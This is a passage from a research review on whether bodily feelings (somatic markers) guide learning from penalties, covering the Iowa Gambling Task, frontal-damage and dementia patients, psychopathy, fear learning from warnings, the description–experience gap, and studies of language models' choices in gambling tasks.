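The question in the scenarios, "Would you do this in order to get that?", mixes knowledge with motivation. A patient who answers yes may see nothing wrong with the act, or he may know that it is wrong and intend to do it anyway. One patient said it would be fine to lie on a résumé, which sounds more like missing knowledge, but a single remark is weak evidence.

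### How a somatic marker is supposed to work

Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990) set out an early version of the somatic marker hypothesis in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*. It applies to the dinner guest as follows.

1. The guest tells his joke, the table goes quiet, and his body reacts. His face gets hot and his stomach tightens.
2. His ventromedial prefrontal cortex links this bodily state to the kind of situation he was in and what he did.
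3. At another dinner he thinks of a similar joke. The link brings back part of the bodily state before he has said anything.
4. The feeling makes him attend to what might happen, so that he decides against the joke, or it suppresses the impulse without his noticing.

Damage to the ventromedial cortex would break the link. The patient could still say that the joke would cause offence, but he would feel no bodily warning as he started to tell it. Good feelings can mark an option in the same way, for instance when a dull or painful choice has worked out well before.

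Damasio and colleagues reported that patients with frontal damage had abnormal bodily responses to socially meaningful material but normal responses to simple events such as a loud noise. The patients could therefore still produce bodily responses, but socially meaningful material no longer triggered them.

In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others introduced the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce this kind of failure in the laboratory. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card pays out, but some also carry a penalty. The player does not know how the decks differ or when the game will end.

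| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much. Healthy players usually try them, lose money and move to C and D. Researchers record the player's skin conductance, which rises with sweating. *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision* notes that the skin response takes two or three seconds to appear, so researchers count the five seconds before a choice as anticipation and the five seconds after the outcome as reaction.

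In the early studies, healthy players began to sweat more before they drew from a bad deck. Patients with ventromedial damage did not, and kept drawing from the bad decks. The two adults injured in infancy behaved the same way, although their skin responded normally to a sudden loud noise. In a 1997 study by Bechara and colleagues, healthy players started to choose well before they could explain why, which suggested that the bodily signal came before conscious knowledge and guided it.

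### Doubts about the gambling task

Players may consciously know more than that study suggested. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland examined what participants consciously knew about the decks and concluded that explaining their choices didn't require an unconscious marker. If a player can already say that deck B is costing him money, the sweat on his fingers may be a result of that knowledge.

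Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah questioned what the patients' failure meant. In the original task, deck B pays $100 eight times before its first penalty. A player who has come to like the deck then has to change his mind, which psychologists call reversal learning. People with ventromedial damage are generally poor at this. Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks looked bad from the start. The patients then did about as well as healthy people, which is hard to explain if they cannot form markers at all.

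Bechara and his colleagues replied that the marker may make reversal possible by acting as a stop signal after a bad outcome. Turnbull and colleagues found evidence that the task tests more than reversal. People with schizophrenia performed normally on the standard task, but when the good decks later changed, those with the most severe negative symptoms, such as lack of motivation, fell to near chance. Someone can therefore do well on the gambling task and badly at reversal, but the finding does not show that a bodily signal is responsible for the success.

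In healthy people, the link between sweating and choosing well is weak. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined the available studies in *Sweating the small stuff*. Across 15 of them, players with larger anticipatory sweat responses did better, but the correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance. The hypothesis depends more directly on whether people sweat more before bad decks than before good ones. Only eight studies allowed that comparison, and the effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.10, or about 1% of the variation. Simonovic and colleagues think journals have probably published positive results more readily than negative ones, which would make the true effects even smaller.

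*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) used a simpler game. In the first study, 36 people chose 100 times between two machines that each paid +10 or −10. One machine won half the time throughout. The other won 70% of the time for the first 40 rounds and 30% after that, without any announcement. A second study, also with 36 people, had 200 rounds and two changes. People found the better machine and partly adapted when it became the worse one, but in neither study did sweating before a choice reliably predict a good choice. Both studies were small, as are most in this field, so they could have missed a weak effect. But they make it unlikely that the somatic marker is the main thing guiding healthy people's choices in such games.

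### Patients whose nerves no longer carry the signal

Skin conductance measures the bodily feeling only indirectly. Patients with pure autonomic failure allow a more direct test. The nerves that control their sweating, heart rate and blood pressure degenerate, usually from middle age, while the brain stays largely intact. If people need to feel their bodies react to avoid bad options, these patients should choose badly.

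Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, found that the patients did as well as healthy people on the Iowa Gambling Task and on tests of recognising emotion in faces, working out what others think, and social understanding. They did worse only on a test that asked them to attribute emotions to people. Heims and colleagues thought this test might depend more on the test-taker's own feelings, but wanted further evidence before relying on the result.

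Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that a marker arises in one of two ways, a distinction Damasio's theory made before anyone tested these patients. Simonovic and colleagues explain that in the "body loop", an event changes the state of the body and the brain registers the change. In the "as-if loop", a thought or memory activates the brain regions that represent the body, much as if the body had changed. Someone who has had fifty years' experience of sweating palms and a pounding heart could go on simulating them after the nerves fail.

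This is a fair reply for the social tests, since the patients had learned how to behave long before they became ill. It is less convincing for the gambling task, because nobody had seen the four decks before. The patients had to attach a simulated feeling to each deck during the game, after losses that their bodies barely registered. The theory allows for that, but if normal performance supports the hypothesis when there is a bodily signal, and is taken as evidence of the as-if loop when there isn't, the gambling task cannot count against the hypothesis.

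Testing the as-if loop would require other evidence. Brain scans might show whether the regions that represent the body become active in these patients before a bad choice. Studying someone born without autonomic responses would be a better test, because that person would have no remembered bodily states to simulate. Pure autonomic failure also leaves some bodily feedback intact, such as the feeling of muscles tensing or the face moving. The results are therefore strong evidence against the view that people need live signals from the sweat glands and heart, but much weaker evidence against the view that they need some representation of a bodily state.

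### Patients who lose the knowledge as well

Patients who behave badly after frontal damage may no longer know the rules they break, although many discussions assume they do. One reason to doubt that assumption is frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. Its behavioural form often begins with tactless, impulsive or callous conduct, and relatives notice that the patient no longer seems embarrassed.

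One experiment fits the idea of knowledge without feeling. Scherling, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2017), in *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?*, gave 17 such patients and 35 healthy people a game that made errors hard to avoid. Players had to press one button when they saw an X, or a different button if a beep followed. If they pressed too soon, they were to correct themselves at once. The patients corrected 94% of their errors and the healthy group 99.4%, which was not a reliable difference. Both groups slowed down after a mistake. But the patients' faces showed no increase in embarrassment or amusement, and they did not sweat more. They looked annoyed or unhappy about as much as the healthy group.

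The patients therefore noticed their errors and adjusted to them without any sign of embarrassment. This is evidence against the idea that people need embarrassment to learn from a mistake, at least when someone has told them what to do about it. It is weaker evidence about norms, because pressing the wrong button does not offend anyone. The researchers had also excluded anyone who corrected fewer than half of their errors.

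In *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017) tested social knowledge more directly. They studied 19 patients who had the behavioural form, semantic dementia (which destroys the knowledge of what words and things mean), or features of both. For each question, the patients chose which of two answers went better with a prompt. For "You ignore your employers' requests at work", the right answer was that your standard of living falls, and the wrong one was that someone attacks you violently. Other questions covered immediate consequences or the similarity of social concepts, such as whether "courage" or "controlled" is closer to "adventurous".

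| Questions about | Healthy people correct | Patients correct | Patients impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social concepts | 89.8% | 65.7% | 16 of 19 |
| Immediate consequences | 97.4% | 90.3% | 10 of 19 |
| Long-term consequences | 87.2% | 75.4% | 9 of 19 |
| Abstract figures (comparison task) | 90.6% | 92.8% | 1 of 19 |

Guessing gets half of these questions right, so the gaps are larger than they look. If everyone guesses when they don't know, a score of 65.7% means knowing about 31% of the answers, and 89.8% means about 80%. The patients matched abstract figures as well as anyone, so they understood what the task required. Their deficits also differed. Five did much worse on long-term than on immediate consequences, although for one of them the likelihood of the listed consequences may explain the difference.

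Zahn and colleagues conclude that many patients have lost the knowledge of how to behave rather than the ability to control their urges, and that nobody can expect them to act on knowledge they no longer have. Someone who cannot foresee losing his job will look impulsive when he insults his manager, even if his self-control is intact.

The scores don't fully support that conclusion. All the patients who took a picture-naming test did badly on it, and 12 of the 19 were impaired on similar questions about animals, so their trouble with social concepts was part of a wider loss of meaning. Other studies found patients who knew the possible consequences of their behaviour but were not concerned about them. In one that Zahn and colleagues discuss, all 16 patients could describe such consequences, and 12 said they were not very worried. Zahn and colleagues suggest that earlier tests, including those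 E.V.R. passed, relied on familiar rules and immediate consequences, which patients may still know after losing knowledge of remote consequences. This is a reasonable suspicion about E.V.R., but nobody has shown that he would have failed the newer test.

de Boer, van den Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Impairments in knowledge of social norms*, found a pattern that complicates matters further. They asked 34 patients with the behavioural form and 56 healthy relatives of patients 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is acceptable to spit on the floor or to ask a colleague's age. The patients got 15.0 right on average and the relatives 19.0. One would expect patients known for tactlessness to call rude behaviour acceptable, but they did so only slightly more often than the relatives (2.0 against 1.0 out of 12), and the difference was not reliable. Most of their extra errors went the other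 way. They rejected 5.1 of the 10 acceptable acts, compared with 2.1 for the relatives.

In their answers, these patients were too strict. This may partly reflect a habit of answering "no". Someone who said no to everything would score 12 out of 22 without ever approving of a violation, and heavily one-sided answers were more common among the patients. de Boer and colleagues suggest that patients may still know the norm but be unable to adjust it to the setting, for example by applying the rule against eating with one's fingers even when the food is chips. If so, they still know the prohibitions, which are easy to put into words, but can no longer tell when they apply.

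The dementia studies show that bad conduct after frontal damage is not by itself evidence that a patient knows the norms but lacks the motivation to follow them. Researchers have to test each patient's knowledge, with questions about particular settings and delayed consequences as well as simple rules.

### Psychopathy and the moral–conventional distinction

Psychopathy is what most people think of when they imagine someone who knows the rules and doesn't care. Psychologists diagnose it from an interview and records of the person's life, looking for signs such as callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsive crime. Most people with the diagnosis have no visible brain injury.

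For some years researchers thought that psychopaths had a gap in their knowledge too. The evidence came from a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel and others had developed with children. The researcher describes a moral transgression, such as hitting another child, and a conventional one, such as talking in class, and asks whether each would be all right if the teacher allowed it. From an early age, children tend to say that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong. In 1995, James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders. The psychopaths did not draw the distinction, and they were less likely than the others to mention the victim when explaining why an act was wrong.

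Oddly, the men's mistake was to say that talking in class would be wrong even if someone in authority permitted it, not that hitting would be fine with permission. Men held in a secure institution have an obvious reason to condemn everything a psychologist asks them about. Blair recognised that this might explain their answers, but his test could not rule it out.

In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed the incentive to condemn everything by telling participants in advance how many of the listed acts most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them. Among 109 prisoners, the overall psychopathy score did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but some of its components did, and so did intelligence. The early finding therefore did not hold up in a larger sample with a better test, though a small deficit tied to particular traits is still possible. A 2018 meta-analysis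 by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld also found only small associations between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

*Psychopaths Know Right From Wrong But Don't Care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) reported that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people do. The study measured their judgments but inferred their indifference largely from the diagnosis. The combination is still plausible, because these men can tell a researcher which acts others condemn, and their records show how little that knowledge restrained them. They may be a better example than E.V.R. of people who know norms without being motivated by them, because they harm others in ways they can describe.

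A person might follow a norm because he cares about the people it protects, because he dreads their reaction, or because he thinks of himself as decent. Psychopathy weakens all of these motives to some extent, so we cannot conclude from it that the missing motivation is a fear of disapproval, or tell which motive normally makes people follow norms.

### Whether judging that one ought to act must motivate

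Philosophers have long argued about whether someone can sincerely judge that they ought to do something and have no motivation to do it. Motivational internalists hold that such a judgement necessarily comes with some motivation. If a man says he ought to visit his sick mother but feels no inclination to go, they doubt that he means it. Externalists hold that the judgement and the motivation are separate, and that they usually occur together because most people want to do what is right. Their standard example is the amoralist, who makes sincere moral judgements but is not moved by them.

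In 2003, the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that patients like E.V.R. are real amoralists. Her argument comes to this.

1. If internalism is true, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to some degree to do it.
2. Patients with ventromedial damage sincerely judge that they ought to do certain things.
3. In at least some of these cases, they have no motivation to do them.
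4. So internalism is false.

Internalists have denied each of the first three steps. Michael Smith's version of internalism applies only to people who are practically rational, and a patient who cannot turn his conclusions into choices is arguably not. This restriction protects the theory, but Roskies objects that it leaves little more than the claim that people are motivated when nothing interferes with their motivation.

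A second reply is that the patients use "ought" only to report what other people think they ought to do, a use R. M. Hare described. But E.V.R. had used moral words normally for decades and gave good reasons for his answers, so there is no independent sign that he had stopped meaning them. The reply is more convincing for the two patients injured in infancy, who may never have learned what the words mean to other people. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine add that the tests mostly concerned invented characters. A patient who can say what a man in a story should do may never think "I ought to do this now" when he is in such a situation himself.

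The third premise also goes beyond the evidence. Internalism requires only some motivation, which a stronger wish could outweigh, so a patient who doesn't sweat before a choice, or who chooses badly, may still have had a weak inclination to choose well. No one has the measure of motivation, separate from both conduct and sweating, that is needed to settle this.

The dispute has limited bearing on social norms. The judgement that people at such tables expect guests not to joke about divorce is a belief about other people, and no internalist thinks that it must motivate anyone. A tourist can know that the locals disapprove of shorts in church and feel no wish to change. Bicchieri also treats the expectations and the preference for meeting them as separate parts of following a norm. Internalism becomes relevant only when a learner goes beyond "they expect this of me" to "I ought to do it". The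 tests of predicting appropriateness that language models pass require only the first kind of judgement, so success on them implies nothing about motivation, whichever side is right.

### Language models on the gambling task

If learning from penalties required a bodily feeling, a language model should do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 120 people, most of them around 20 years old, at two universities in China over 80 rounds of the task. The researchers replaced the card decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs to make it harder for the models to rely on descriptions of the task in their training text.

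All five models beat the human average, by margins ranging from 1.1 standard deviations for GPT-4o to 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1. People ended up choosing the two good chests about equally often, while most of the models clearly favoured one. In the last ten rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the good chest that rarely gave penalties 88% of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

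The models had an advantage that has nothing to do with feeling. Before each choice, the prompt listed every earlier round, with the chest, the reward and any penalty. People saw the result of the round and their running total, and had to remember the rest. The equations that Li and colleagues fitted to the choices show how much this could matter. They assume that a player keeps an expectation *E* for each chest and updates it after every round:

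*E*(new) = *A* × *E*(old) + *u*,

where *u* is the value of the latest outcome if the player chose that chest, and zero otherwise. The number *A* is the share of the old expectation that survives a round. It averaged 0.71 for people, 0.86 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1. After ten rounds, a penalty would keep 0.71¹⁰, or about 3%, of its original weight for a person, about 21% for GPT-4o and about 80% for DeepSeek-R1. A player with a complete written record has little reason to forget.

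The same equations include a number for how heavily losses count compared with equal gains. It averaged 1.1 for people and 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-4o's was 0.7. A high value means that penalties had a large effect on the choices, but it isn't evidence that the penalties hurt.

A fairer comparison would give people the written record as well. In earlier work that Wright and Rakow describe, a running count of past wins and losses helped people find the better of two machines, but sometimes made them slower to switch when the machines changed. Giving the record to patients with ventromedial damage would be even more informative. If they then chose well, their problem would seem to be keeping track of losses or revising a first impression. If they could read out the losses from deck B and still drew from it, Damasio's explanation would seem much more plausible.

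*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something like a mood affects how models play. Small open models wrote a scene that would make someone angry, anxious, sad or happy, then played the game with the scene still in the conversation. The models learned to prefer the good decks, and the scenes had no significant effect on average, although anger made some models settle on a deck sooner or stick with a bad start. In people, moods do shift early choices in this task. The somatic marker hypothesis makes no clear prediction here, because a somatic marker has to come from a particular option's past results, not from an unrelated scene.

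Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, came closer to building a marker. A very small model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. Without intervention, the model strongly preferred blue. Glover recorded the pattern of internal activity that distinguished the model's processing of an emotional experience, and added that pattern back in while the model was choosing.

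| What the model received | Chose the safe path |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The emotion pattern only | 22% |
| A written account of what had happened | 52% |
| The written account and the emotion pattern | 80% |

Glover compares the model that had only the written account to a patient with ventromedial damage, who knows about the danger but doesn't reliably act on that knowledge. The resemblance is suggestive, but each figure comes from 40 answers, and the added pattern was strong enough to send about half of the model's responses off topic. None of the four conditions added an equally strong pattern unrelated to emotion, which might have weakened the preference for blue just as much and allowed the model to choose based on the written account. A larger model might also have avoided the blue path based on the account alone, as the models in the treasure-chest game did with their records.

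The models' success shows that a system can choose well after penalties without a body or feelings. Damasio's hypothesis was about people, who have limited memories and often have to decide before they can work anything out, and they may not solve the problem the way a machine does. But the models' success does weaken one argument for the hypothesis. Since keeping a record of wins and losses is enough to win the gambling task, a healthy person's good score is not evidence that a marker guided her, and the case for markers has to rest on the patients and the skin responses. A dinner guest has about a second to decide whether to make a joke and no list of past jokes and their penalties to consult, so a quick feeling could still help him, even though a model with a complete record can do without one.

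## Being told of a penalty and suffering one

In laboratory experiments, people who have only been told that something will hurt them fear and avoid it about as much as people it has already hurt. The two groups differ more in how they judge the risk of a rare penalty. People who read the odds tend to act as if the penalty were more likely than it is. People who learn from their own results often haven't experienced the penalty yet, or experienced it once and never tried again. Nearly all of these experiments used electric shocks, unpleasant noises or small sums of money, so they are only indirect evidence about social costs.

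### Three ways to acquire a fear

In 1977 the psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed that people acquire fears by being hurt, by seeing someone else hurt or frightened, or by being told about a danger. Skversky-Blocq, Haaker and Shechner (2021) point out in *Watch and Learn* that children get most of their early lessons about danger second-hand. A toddler who has heard enough warnings stays away from the stove without ever having burned herself.

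In 2004, Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared three ways of learning to associate a face with shocks. One group received shocks while looking at a picture of a face, another watched someone else receive them, and a third was only told that shocks would come with the face. Cameron, Schlund and Dymond (2015) report in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* that the three groups later sweated about equally when they saw the face.

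It is unclear whether people who learn by watching have to share the other person's feelings. In one experiment, participants asked to empathise with the person receiving shocks later reacted more strongly themselves, but this did not happen when the experiment was repeated. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues conclude that knowing how strongly the other person reacted may be enough.

### The same warning with and without the shock

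A person who suffers a penalty several times also learns how often it comes, which a brief warning may not mention. To isolate the effect of the penalty itself, researchers have to give everyone the same information. Raes, De Houwer and colleagues (2014) did this with 32 students in *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?* (in the title, CS is the warning cue and US is the shock).

The researchers gave each student one shock at the start. They then showed three snowflake patterns and explained that a shock would sometimes follow two of them but never the third. In a training phase, each pattern appeared nine times. A real shock followed the first pattern three times. After the second pattern, the students saw a picture of a lightning bolt instead, supposedly to spare them too many shocks before the main experiment. The researchers then announced that all shocks would be real from then on, but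 they gave no more, so nobody ever felt a shock after the second pattern.

In the first third of this test, students reported more fear of the pattern that had come with shocks than of the one they knew only from the warning. By the second third, the difference was no longer reliable. Throughout the test, their expectation of a shock and their sweating were about the same for both patterns. Hearing that the shocks would be real also immediately raised their fear of the pattern they knew only from the warning, relative to the safe one.

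The effect of the real shocks on fear was not reliably larger than their effect on expectation, so the data do not quite support the conclusion that a warning conveys what to expect and suffering the penalty adds some dread. The study could also have missed small effects on expectation and sweating. The lightning bolt may have made the second pattern somewhat frightening by itself, which would hide part of the effect of the real shocks.

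### Acting on a warning

For norms, what people do matters more than what they fear. Dymond, Schlund and colleagues (2012), in *Safe From Harm*, tested whether people avoid a shock as reliably when they have not learned to do so from experience as when they have. All 90 participants first learned that a shock followed a circle of one colour but not a circle of another. They then learned to cancel the shock by pressing a key.

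One group dealt only with these two circles and found the right key by trial and error. A second group was also told to press the key whenever a new circle appeared. The third group had to infer that another circle was dangerous. For instance, they first learned that the nonsense word "Zid" went with both blue and green, and then received shocks after blue. When green appeared, they pressed the key about 70% of the time, although green had never come with a shock and nobody had warned them about it.

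In the final test, which involved no shocks, people avoided the circle they had heard about and the one they had reasoned about roughly as often as the one that had come with shocks. They avoided the circle they had heard about more often than the one they had reasoned about. The comparison favours instruction somewhat, because the analysis left out anyone in the second group who had not pressed the key every time the new circle appeared in training. Dymond and colleagues also did not show people an entirely unfamiliar circle, so some may have pressed the key for anything new.

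People can apply what they learn about one danger to similar ones. Cameron and colleagues tested whether they do this differently when they learn what to do from words or from watching. Fifty-four people first received shocks with a circle of one size. Half then heard how to cancel the shock with a mouse click, and half watched a four-minute film of a man doing it. When shown circles of other sizes, the two groups clicked to about the same extent, and both clicked more often the closer the size was to the original.

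### Reading about someone else's penalty

The participants in these last three experiments had all felt the shock, so they were like a person who has been embarrassed before and hears about another way it could happen.

Kasran, Hughes and De Houwer (2022), in *Learning via instructions about observations*, studied people whose position was closer to a reader's. In one of their experiments, 60 people learned about a man who sometimes heard an unpleasant noise through his headphones after a coloured square appeared on his screen. Some watched 12 videos in which he winced at the noise and grew anxious when he saw the square. Others read a description of the videos and saw only two short clips of his face. The researchers then told everyone that the noise might come through their own headphones, but never played it.

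Both groups were more afraid of the square that had come before the noise than of a safe one, and the difference in sweating between the squares was about the same in each group. When rating how strongly they expected the noise, readers separated the two squares by 2.62 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.53 for viewers. This may be partly because the man reacted badly after only four of the dangerous square's six appearances, an irregular pattern that readers could be told outright but viewers had to work out. When asked later, 29 readers correctly remembered that he had sometimes reacted this way, compared with 17 viewers.

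Watching changed people's preferences more than reading did. In two larger experiments, participants either saw a man taste two unfamiliar cookies and react with pleasure or disgust, or read that he would react that way. Both groups expected to like the cookie he had liked, but the preference was stronger among those who watched. Adding examples of his expressions to the written version reduced the difference only slightly.

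These results bear on a dispute about how people learn fears. According to one theory, people act on beliefs such as "this square usually comes before a nasty noise", whether the belief came from a shock, a film or a sentence. According to another, repeated pain also builds a more automatic response that words affect only indirectly, so people who have only heard a warning should sweat less than people who have felt the penalty. In both the snowflake experiment and the headphone experiment, the two groups sweated about the same amount, which favours the first theory, although neither study was large.

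Warnings are probably less effective for social costs than for these penalties. The researchers could say exactly which pattern was dangerous, and participants had little reason to doubt them. Raes and colleagues asked 16 students whether the instructions were credible, and 15 said they were. A friend who advises the guest against joking about divorce may be wrong about this host, or may simply dislike his jokes. A shock also feels much the same whoever presses the button, whereas the hurt of a silence depends on who is silent. The experiments show that people can learn to fear and avoid a penalty from words, but not that ordinary social advice works as well.

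### How often the joke goes wrong

When a penalty is rare, an accurate warning can affect choices differently from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues showed this with 100 students in Israel in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half of the students read the odds for each option. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random according to that button's odds. They could press as often as they liked for free, and then chose one button to play for real money.

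| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice between losses is the one most like a social risk. Most of the students who read the odds accepted a certain small loss to avoid a 10% chance of a large one, while most of those who sampled outcomes took the chance. Psychologists call such differences the description–experience gap. People who read the odds choose as if they give rare events more weight than their probability warrants, while people who sample choose as if they give them less.

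The main reason is that people take small samples. The students pressed the two buttons about 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. Suppose a kind of joke has a 1 in 20 chance of going badly wrong each time it is told. Someone who tells it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it go wrong.

| Failures in ten tellings | People out of 1,000 | Failure rate each has seen |
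|---|---|---|
| None | 599 | 0% |
| One | 315 | 10% |
| Two or more | 86 | 20% or more |

None of them has seen the true failure rate of 5%. Most have reason to think the joke is safe, and the rest have reason to think it is at least twice as risky as it is. A teller needs to tell it 14 times to have an even chance of seeing at least one failure, and 90 times to be 99% sure of seeing one. He may also undercount his failures, because he will count a listener who smiles politely and then stops inviting him as a success.

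Whether these errors matter depends on how bad a failure is. If a laugh gains 1 and a failure loses 30, the average result of telling the joke is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55, and most people who have told it ten times will wrongly carry on. If a failure loses only 12, the joke is worth telling, with an average gain of 0.35. But someone who reads that it fails once in 20 times, and treats that as once in ten, will expect to lose 0.3 and keep quiet. The 315 people who have seen it fail once would make the same mistake if they assumed that their own failure rate was the true one.

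*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews the many studies that followed. When the rare event had a probability of 5% or less, as with the joke, choices after reading the odds and choices after sampling differed by 13.3 percentage points on average. Sampling error cannot explain every such difference. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) found that described and experienced choices differ even when both outcomes of the risky option are equally likely. In that case, people who learned from outcomes were more willing to gamble for gains than over losses, the reverse of what people usually do when they read the odds.

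In most of this research, "experience" means seeing outcomes one at a time, not necessarily bearing losses. The Israeli students, for example, pressed the buttons at no cost. In studies of choices between a risky and a safe option, the average gap was 18.7 points when people could sample freely and 22.7 points when every press won or lost them something. Bearing the losses therefore seems to add little to the gap, at least when they are small sums of money. Someone who read accounts of the joke one at a time could misjudge it in much the same way as someone who told it.

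People usually have both a warning and some experience, and Hertwig and Wulff report that the experience often influences them more. A warning has more influence if it comes before the first attempt than after a run of successes. The guest's friend should therefore warn him before the first dinner, because by the tenth he will have nine good evenings to weigh against her advice.

### Giving up after one failure

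A guest whose joke fails the first time has the opposite problem. If he never tells it again, he may go on thinking it always fails. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. A cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either, so it never finds out that most lids are harmless. They offer the effect as an alternative to explaining caution by people's character.

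In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains why the errors run in one direction. A learner who overestimates an option keeps choosing it, and the results eventually correct her. If she underestimates it, she avoids it and gets no results that could change her mind. Trying the option less often is enough to produce this bias, even if she never gives it up completely.

If each of the 1,000 people stops telling the joke after its first failure, about 620 of them will stop before their twentieth telling. They will have seen a failure rate higher than the true one, and they will never collect the evidence to correct it. If the penalty for a failure is only 12, all of them will have given up a joke that was worth telling. This can happen even if none of them is unusually timid or misremembers what happened.

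Social anxiety can work this way. Dymond and colleagues describe a socially anxious person who stays away from new social situations because something unpleasant might happen. He therefore misses almost every chance to find out that it usually doesn't. A penalty that he suffered, or only imagined, has changed his behaviour a great deal and left him with a false belief. Avoidance may explain why such a fear lasts, but not how it began, and the shock experiment tested neither.

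The host can make the same kind of mistake about the guest. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* argues that bad first impressions last longer than good ones because people see less of those they dislike. If the host stops seeing him after the divorce joke, she will miss the times when he is considerate. A colleague who made the same joke would have a better chance of changing her mind, because they would have to keep meeting.

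The lesson of a bad outcome can also fade when a person has to continue the activity. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who braked and accelerated less sharply for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month, their risky driving increased again, though not to its earlier level. One interpretation is that each safe journey made the collision count for less. A person who can stay at home does not build up such a record, and a description may be more useful to him than experience. A friend who says that most people at that table tell worse jokes gives him information he cannot get while he stays away.

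### What people write down

Text could in principle correct both errors. If all 1,000 people stopped after their first failure but recorded every telling, a reader could find the true rate by adding up the records. After ten dinners, for example, about 401 people would have failed and stopped, and the group would have told the joke about 8,025 times. Dividing 401 by 8,025 gives 5%, although no single person's record shows that figure. So someone who reads many people's full histories can avoid a mistake that nearly all of the writers make.

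But people do not record every telling. A disastrous evening makes a good story, and an evening when everyone laughed a little does not. If *f* is the share of failures that people write about and *s* is the share of successes, then

odds of failure in the text = true odds of failure × (*f* ÷ *s*).

If people write about half of the failures and one success in 200, *f* ÷ *s* is 100. The true odds of failure are 1 to 19, so the odds in the text are about 5.3 to 1. A reader who treated the accounts as a fair sample would conclude that the joke fails 84% of the time. These reporting rates are invented, but any large difference between them would have a similar effect. The accounts would also distort how severe the penalties seem, because a host who shouts and throws a guest out will appear in more stories than one who winces and changes the subject.

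Hertwig and Wulff discuss a comparable case, in which a new parent finds websites that focus on severe reactions to a vaccine. What she reads is unrepresentative, and people also tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them. Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. For example, people who were asked to picture themselves committing an armed robbery and getting arrested raised their estimates of how likely these events were.

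This selection may be one reason why language models predict too much punishment, but they can avoid the error, because text also contains general statements about how people usually react. For example, an advice columnist may write that most hosts let a bad joke pass, which summarises many evenings nobody wrote about. A model could also learn that people prefer to write about disasters, and allow for it. However, neither a person nor a model can calculate the true rate from the number of stories without knowing *f* and *s*.

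### Language models given odds or outcomes

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested whether language models also show a description–experience gap. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, they gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. Sometimes the gamble came with its odds, such as a 70% chance of $100. At other times it came as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the reader had to judge the odds. They call the resulting difference a description–history gap.

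Models trained to reason step by step through mathematical problems behaved differently from models built mainly for conversation. Overall, the choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an imaginary player who always takes the higher average payoff, and they changed only moderately when a list replaced the odds. For the leading conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5 and the choices changed greatly. Smaller reasoning models with public parameters also changed their choices a good deal, so training in mathematics does not entirely remove the gap between choosing from odds and choosing from a list.

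When they saw a list, the people in this study instead chose more like the imaginary player. Each list contained at least 20 outcomes that someone else had already drawn, whereas the Israeli students decided for themselves when to stop and typically looked at about seven outcomes per button. This may be one reason the lists did not mislead people in the same way. Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, which they chose partly because people tend to depart from the best average payoff on them. The size of these gaps may therefore differ for other choices.

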